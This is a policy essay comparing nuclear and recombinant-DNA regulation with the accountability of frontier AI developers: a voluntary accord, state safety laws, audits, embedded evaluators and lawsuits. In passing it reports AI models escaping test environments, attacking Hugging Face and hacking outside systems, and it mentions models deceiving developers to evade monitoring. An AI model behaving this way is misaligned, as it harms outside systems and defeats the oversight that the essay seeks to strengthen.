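By 1954 officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in nuclear power. A new Atomic Energy Act opened the technology to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: making weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by two historians at the agency that now regulates nuclear power, concludes that a single agency could not do all three properly.

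The conflict arose because nobody had run large reactors for long. Engineers could not say how likely a serious accident was, so each licence depended on judgement. Approving a doubtful reactor soon gave the AEC progress to show Congress, while any accident was improbable and probably years away. If the AEC waited for more tests, the delay was certain and counted as a failure of its own programme. A regulator with no duty to promote reactors would still have heard complaints about delay, but would not have been missing its own goals. The commissioners could repeatedly resolve doubts in favour of building without taking a bribe or thinking that they had neglected safety.

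In 1956, for example, a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design than those in earlier applications, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could operate there without endangering the public. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, then told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction.

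When another commissioner revealed the advisers' doubts, the AEC offered their report to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential. It refused to give Michigan's governor a copy. On 2 August it granted the permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do." He explained that waiting might delay an important programme.

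The permit was conditional, and the company still had to answer the safety questions before it could run the reactor. But by then it would have built the plant, so a refusal would have been far more expensive.

The oversight committee was angry about the secrecy, but it was also pressing the AEC to develop reactors faster. This weakened its oversight, because it often complained that the AEC was too slow when it should have asked whether the AEC was moving too quickly.

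Congress did win some openness in 1957, when the industry needed government insurance. Private insurers would cover each reactor for only $60 million, and a General Electric executive said the company would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more. Congress added $500 million of cover. Senator Clinton Anderson attached conditions requiring the AEC to hold public hearings on reactor applications and publish its safety advisers' reports. The AEC disliked these conditions but accepted them to get the insurance.

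### The case for combining the two jobs

The AEC's defenders had a reasonable argument. Few people understood reactors, and most who did worked on developing them. After the Detroit dispute, the oversight committee's staff considered separate agencies but advised against them, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have had trouble recruiting qualified people. Utilities also needed persuading, since they doubted that nuclear power would soon be profitable, and many might not have tried it without government research and insurance.

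The Atomic Energy Commission did not ignore safety. In 1968, most nuclear plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity its rules allowed in liquids and less than 1% of the amount allowed in gases.

The argument weakened as the industry grew. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. The commission also moved money from safety research on existing designs to the fast breeder reactor, its favoured project.

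In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. Real cores were 12 feet long and had a different design, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result quiet, even from the oversight committee, while it wrote new rules. It feared licensing delays and was seeking political support for the breeder reactor. When the news came out, the agency lost more trust than it had to lose over the test itself.

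In October 1971 the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry executives that the agency had been justified in protecting them while nuclear power was getting started. He said they should not expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles" now that nuclear power was approaching maturity.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) compared spending on the two jobs:

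| Financial year | Civilian reactor development and regulation | Regulation alone | Regulation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $239 million | $9 million | 3.8% |
| 1971 | $232 million | $16 million | 6.9% |
| 1974 | $386 million | $54 million | 14.0% |

The committee called the regulatory side "weak and undernourished", though its share had been rising for years. The committee wanted the new regulator to have its own research staff so it would not depend on the developers for safety evidence.

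By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate its regulation from its development. President Gerald Ford signed a law to do this on 11 October 1974, and the following January the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation while another agency took over development (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

Critics had accused the AEC of serving the industry it regulated. For the 1950s, that charge is hard to support under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires the industry to have helped cause the shift in policy. Congress had ordered the AEC to promote nuclear power, and the AEC was courting hesitant companies. The charge is more plausible for the late 1960s, when utilities complained bitterly about delays and the AEC tried to speed up licensing. Walker's longer history for the NRC refers to a "statutory conflict of interest", which better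 describes the whole period. An agency can favour an industry because of the duties legislators gave it, before the industry has done anything to capture it. Separating the duties removes that cause, but it does not stop the industry from lobbying the new regulator.

### The pause and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another scientist phoned to object, and Berg postponed the work. Within two years, new methods had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources, and worried biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate.

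A committee led by Berg responded in July 1974 by asking scientists worldwide to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. The fullest account of the meeting is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued the first federal guidelines, so he had a stake in how people remembered them. Berg chose the final list of guests. Sixteen journalists attended, but agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

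The scientists disagreed sharply over details, but on the last morning they voted to end the pause and match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, with only four or five opposed. An NIH committee adopted their statement as interim rules the next day.

The NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They combined secure laboratories, graded from P1 to P4, with weakened organisms that were unlikely to survive outside. They applied only to NIH-funded research, so private companies could ignore them.

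Scientists had paused valuable work before anyone was hurt and before any law required it, which is more than most industries have done. But they also decided what would be debated. The historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that participants at the meeting considered under what conditions the research should proceed, not whether it should. Their framework gave no role to the people who lived near the laboratories.

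Participants had received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, calling for public participation, but they did not formally discuss it. Lawyers at the meeting warned that the public would insist on a say, and by Fredrickson's account this made the scientists more determined to finish by themselves. Berg, quoted in *Trust in Science*, later wrote that they had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

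A narrow agenda can leave out practical hazards as well as moral questions. In 1976, members of Science for the People surveyed 150 technicians, students and others at MIT and drew attention to poor safety training and a lack of clean places to eat.

### The Cambridge review board

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified section, describing the project as a renovation without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. But some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plan, and in June 1976 a cover story about it reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarrelled with the university.

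The city council held two crowded hearings. It then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Scheffler, however, describes the moratorium as covering all recombinant DNA research. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on whether the research might harm public health.

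City manager James Sullivan had to choose the members. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. He expected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens to split into camps competing for the neutral votes. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because he thought it would be hard to find scientists who had not already taken sides, and because scientists had an interest in the result.

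Sullivan instead appointed residents, including the city's health commissioner, a specialist in infectious diseases, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a former mayor, a former councillor and a member of a neighbourhood committee. The board also included Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar sympathetic to Science for the People, so it was not quite as neutral as Sullivan suggested. Cambridge Day reports that the board had only seven members, none with experience of biological research.

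The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports. It met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. Members heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead, on conditions stricter than the federal ones. The council wrote these into law by nine votes to none in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) included these requirements:

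- Laboratories had to train all their staff in safety and submit a manual of procedures to a new city committee.
- Each institution's own safety committee had to include a technician and a community representative whom the city approved.
- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened organisms.
- Institutions had to check whether the organisms were surviving in laboratory workers and report unusual illnesses.
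- Nobody could carry out the most dangerous class of experiments in the city.

A violation could cost $200 a day, which was trivial for Harvard, but the city could also close the laboratory.

The board's work is good evidence that people without scientific training can reach a careful decision on a technical subject if they have time and can question experts who disagree. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent Harvard scientists on opposite sides, both praised it. But the board had reached a compromise, which is easier for both sides to praise, and Meselson might have been less approving of a ban. The board also did less to broaden the question than to involve more kinds of people in judging the risks, since it declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering beyond its scope.

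The city's decision forced some Harvard researchers to borrow laboratory space elsewhere, and the molecular biologist David Baltimore complained that it forbade work that federal rules allowed. When Fredrickson looked back 15 years after Asilomar, none of the feared disasters had occurred. The precautions may have been unnecessary, but neither the scientists nor the board could have known that in 1976.

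### Companies and local rules

In California, some early biotechnology companies chose towns where they expected lenient rules. When the biotechnology company Biogen considered locating in Cambridge in 1980, it told the city that the location was "only a preference". But it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the surrounding towns had not yet decided what they would allow, while in Cambridge, one executive wrote, the battle "has been fought".

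By then the 1977 rules had lapsed because of a drafting mistake. Biogen helped the city revive them and extend them to manufacturing. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but successfully opposed a full annual review of its permit because it did not want to spend millions on a plant that the city might soon close.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting, officials would not issue a permit, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge.

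Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and 90 of its communities had passed recombinant DNA rules by 2024. Scheffler argues that these rules helped the industry by making public opposition more predictable. The rules did not drive the industry away, but the universities would have attracted companies anyway, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

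They did give the city a way to hold companies accountable. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president ended up taking water samples from the sewers and answering pointed questions from city officials.

### When to decide, and who should

Cambridge set its conditions before Harvard had finished its laboratory, so the university could still change its plans fairly cheaply. The AEC let utilities build first and answer some safety questions later, which made problems found late expensive to fix. But early rules rest on thin evidence and are likely to be wrong in places. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from the end of 1978, as scientists learned more. Cambridge let its committee review experiments that the NIH had moved to a lower risk level. Both could revise overly cautious rules much more easily than the AEC could have corrected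 a reactor beside Lake Erie.

Experts still disagree about how far scientists should govern themselves. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* reports interviews that covered both AI and biotechnology. One AI expert saw a tension between giving control to those with expertise and putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". A second interviewee said self-governance was the only kind of governance that seemed to be happening in AI, but the EU and several US states have since passed binding laws. A biotechnology respondent complained, "we can't get anyone else to govern us." Another thought self-government was the only option, because only people at the cutting edge understood the issues. The paper also casts doubt on self-governance by noting that a voluntary consortium that screens orders for synthetic genes covers only about 80% of them.

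The last respondent was right that regulators need researchers' knowledge, but researchers can provide it without making the decision. In Cambridge, they appeared as witnesses, and residents weighed what they said. This depended on experts who would challenge the project in public, and several came from Harvard's own biology department.

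## What could make AI companies and their regulators answerable to the public?

The city of Cambridge could question Harvard's scientists, set conditions for their work, and close a laboratory that broke those conditions. Frontier AI developers face weaker constraints, some of them voluntary commitments and others duties under state law. These can be compared by what they reveal, who judges the company, what penalty follows a violation, and how the industry could capture them.

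### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. The other signatories were chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment.

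The Accord has four undertakings, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
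4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

A company that did all this would give its directors a much better view of its risks, but the public might learn nothing, because none of the four undertakings requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

The Accord has no legal force. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin compares the Accord's wording with that of the binding security agreements he used to negotiate with companies for the US Treasury. The Accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever prove that a company had broken such a promise. The Accord uses "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to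 establish safety standards and best practices.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the pact needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

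The regular meetings are the part the industry could most easily capture. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its safety framework. If the six companies agreed on a weak test for dangerous behaviour, each could cite that consensus to justify using it. Cooperation could also produce a better test than any company would design alone, so the remedy is to keep the meetings but admit outsiders and publish the minutes.

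A voluntary promise can become enforceable if the company repeats it in a document that a law covers. Suppose a developer writes in its SB 53 framework that an outside evaluator will check every frontier model before release, and then releases one unchecked. California's attorney general could sue it for breaking its framework, though nobody could sue it for ignoring the Accord. A developer could avoid this risk by writing a vague framework.

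### What state law requires

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If a developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months.

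New York's RAISE Act uses much of the same language, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 follows both but adds audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
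| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
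| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

These laws give officials much more information than they give the public. In California, incident reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Voters who read that developers reported three incidents last year would not know which company to worry about. Some secrecy is necessary because a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit, but there is less reason for it once the developer has fixed the weakness. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and publishes detailed findings that name the airline.

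SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An autonomous cyberattack counts if it leads to catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. These limits help explain why OpenAI had no duty to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually caused harm.

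The same amendments lowered the maximum fine from $10 million. New York also cut its maximum fines, which were $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would cost the same developer $1.5 billion. American fines this small work mainly through the publicity they bring, unless a state can prove many separate violations.

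New York's law is easier to strengthen than California's. New York's new office can issue rules, including additional reporting requirements, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). But that power also gives companies more reason to try to capture the office, and rulemaking takes place in agency proceedings that few voters follow and where businesses usually submit most of the comments.

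### Audits in Illinois

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. They then have 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state. Earlier versions of the California and New York laws also required audits, but the final laws do not, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

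The audit checks whether the developer obeyed the law and followed its framework, but not whether the framework is any good. A developer that promises to run only two easy tests therefore passes if it runs them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, sets rules for auditors. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and may restrict note-taking. The state receives the redacted report. If an auditor found that a developer had skipped a security test and the developer redacted the details to protect its cybersecurity, the attorney general would know that something was missing but might have to go to court to learn what it was.

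The main weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Under the normal system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

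A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model, so the effect might be smaller in Illinois. But the state could copy the design fairly cheaply. SB 315 already lets the emergency management agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. The legislature could also let the agency assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from those fees.

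### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than any state requires by letting outside evaluators work in their offices. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive ones. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators examine it and share their conclusions.

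The arrangement's first big test came three weeks later, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

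That arrangement is reasonable when the evidence clearly supports one conclusion. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who disagreed with METR's had no way to argue with it. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting a second evaluator, or a government agency bound by confidentiality, read the same evidence.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*,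 each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the Accord but not Altman's pledge, though he welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it. The Accord's vague wording may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to replace Altman's pledge with a weaker commitment.

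Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The objection about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, who can order it to change its practices. An evaluator can only publish, and would lose the information that makes its reports useful if Anthropic or OpenAI ended the arrangement.

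Regulators with legal authority could still grow too close to the companies they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a confidential review of its own failures before the financial crisis, and one employee told the reviewer that within three weeks on the job he had seen capture set in. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but few people are qualified to do the work.

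### Two lawsuits

A court can impose much larger penalties than these laws provide and can force a company to hand over documents. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI, which itself disclosed the attack, has called it a "warning shot" and says it has since introduced expensive new safeguards.

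Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic have long answered critics who quote those warnings by arguing that developers who take the danger seriously should build the most advanced models because others would build them anyway.

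Both suits are weeks old, and their claims remain allegations. California's suit would have a court decide whether a company took enough care before a particular event, which courts often do. The nonprofits are asking a judge to halt an industry, a decision most people would expect a legislature to make. They also face a technical obstacle, because private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law, unlike the attorney general, generally have to show that they lost money or property.

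Even a failed lawsuit can bring a company's internal documents to light if it reaches the exchange of evidence. When US states sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s, they obtained millions of pages of internal documents, many of which showed that the companies had known for decades that smoking was harmful and nicotine addictive. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires this kind of evidence, which is seldom available. A company can prevent disclosure by settling early on confidential terms, so an attorney general who settles should insist on publishing the important documents.

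By citing executives' public warnings in complaints, the nonprofits could lead some executives to stop speaking candidly about risk. SB 53 only partly guards against this, because it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but does not require executives to volunteer their opinions.

### Conflicts of interest and hidden contacts

The measures described so far mostly hold companies to account, but others protect the officials who are supposed to judge those companies from industry influence. Birhane and colleagues want binding rules for contact between government and the AI industry, and cite tobacco regulation as a precedent. Governments that joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty agreed to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests, and the treaty's guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary.

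A rule that strict would damage AI regulation. Health officials can tax cigarettes without much help from tobacco companies, but an official who has never seen a frontier model's training logs cannot easily tell which failures matter. Wei and colleagues worry a good deal about capture but still call industry participation an important part of policymaking. Officials can learn from companies and limit their influence by meeting them on the record, asking critics to respond to what the companies said, and checking important claims against data the officials obtained themselves.

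Cooling-off periods restrict what officials may do after they leave office. US law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but they can still advise colleagues who lobby it. There is good evidence that clients pay for personal connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that when a US senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost about 24% of their revenue, even though their expertise had not changed. A longer cooling-off period would give more of those connections time to lose their value.

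The evidence that officials go easy on future employers is weaker. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, and found in 2015 that those who later joined private law firms had on average been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show future employers how good they were. This suggests that governments should restrict lobbying by former officials and keep current ones away from decisions about companies they have worked for or own shares in, but should not ban hiring from the industry.

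Disclosure could also cover the drafts that companies write for officials. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law on 2 June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026). Because the blueprint is public, anyone can compare it with the bills that followed. OpenAI's 2022 white paper for EU officials became public only through a freedom of information request, and the US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress.

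A legislature could require each bill to list the outside groups that proposed wording for it. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared state bills by computer and found more than 10,000 that legislators had, over eight years, copied almost entirely from model legislation written by interest groups. Lobbyists could avoid the rule by making suggestions aloud, so it would work best if legislatures also published records of meetings with lobbyists.

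### Campaign money

Campaign Legal Center proposes better disclosure of donors and stricter enforcement of the rule that super PACs must operate independently of candidates. Its most ambitious aim is to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending on elections, which rests on the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. That would require a reversal by the Court or a constitutional amendment, whereas Congress could improve disclosure with an ordinary law.

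There is a case for reform even if no one can prove that donations buy policy. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump. The following year, Brockman signed the Accord with Trump. Amodei and others signed the same text, and Trump had opposed new AI regulation anyway, so the gift may not have affected the terms. But voters can't be sure of that, and a regulator's decisions lose some of their authority when people reasonably suspect that the regulated companies paid for them.

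Disclosing political donations leaves it to voters to impose any penalty, and few voters choose a candidate because of AI. Campaign finance reform would also need approval from legislators who won under the existing rules. A fair reform would have to restrict Anthropic's gifts to groups that favour regulation as tightly as Brockman's gifts to groups that oppose it.

### Officials who can check, and employees who speak up

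An agency with its own experts does not have to accept a company's account of its models. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society with funding independent of the industry. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission, its own research staff for the same reason.

Frontier developers pay far higher salaries than governments do, so regulators need more money to hire qualified staff. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992 and used them to hire reviewers, and drug approvals became much faster. But the fees expire every five years, and the agency negotiates their terms with the industry before Congress renews them. Industry money does less harm to a regulator's independence when companies cannot threaten to withhold it, so Illinois's approach is safer in this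 respect. Its agency sets the fees itself and divides them among the large developers.

Even well-staffed agencies learn about many failures from employees. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Employees may have been able to expose problems at OpenAI too. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

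SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the employee who made the report monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

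But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also offers no reward, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that money helped to explain who came forward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. A similar share of a $1 million fine would not compensate a researcher for losing a career at a frontier developer, which is another reason the size of the fines matters.

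### Funded public advocates

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which adds a public interest group as a third party to dealings between a regulator and a company. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in their negotiations, and be able to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

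The advocate is meant to make capture harder. Suppose a captured regulator would let a violation pass 40% of the time, and an advocate with the same information would miss it 40% of the time for unrelated reasons. If those failures were independent, both would miss the same violation only 16% of the time. The regulator would also behave better if it expected the advocate to expose a lenient decision. But if the company could win over the advocate too, the failure rate would return to 40%, and the public would be paying for two watchdogs instead of one.

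Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting groups compete to represent the public, so that a group that grew too friendly with the industry could lose the role to a rival. Choosing a group would still be difficult in AI. Groups concerned with children, jobs, civil liberties and catastrophic risk want different things, and some of the best-funded advocates of regulation get money from the industry. Public First Action, which took $20 million from Anthropic, could hardly represent the public in a case about Anthropic. An advocate might also block a sensible compromise to please its supporters.

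Electricity regulation offers a working example. Most US states fund an office to represent consumers when utilities ask to raise prices. In California, customers also pay, through their bills, for independent groups' work in these cases if the state's utilities commission decides that the groups contributed substantially. This gives the groups a reason to bring evidence and not just complaints, but it also lets the regulator decide which of its critics get paid.

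None of the three state AI laws gives an outside group any of the powers that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Incident reports are confidential, and each state's attorney general enforces its law. A legislature could start by letting one publicly funded advocate read the reports and comment on proposed settlements, and later allow it to sue if the attorney general declined to. Companies would object that an advocate might leak their secrets. The Illinois amendment addresses that risk for auditors by having them read sensitive material on the company's premises, with limits on copying and note-taking, and the same rules could apply to an advocate.
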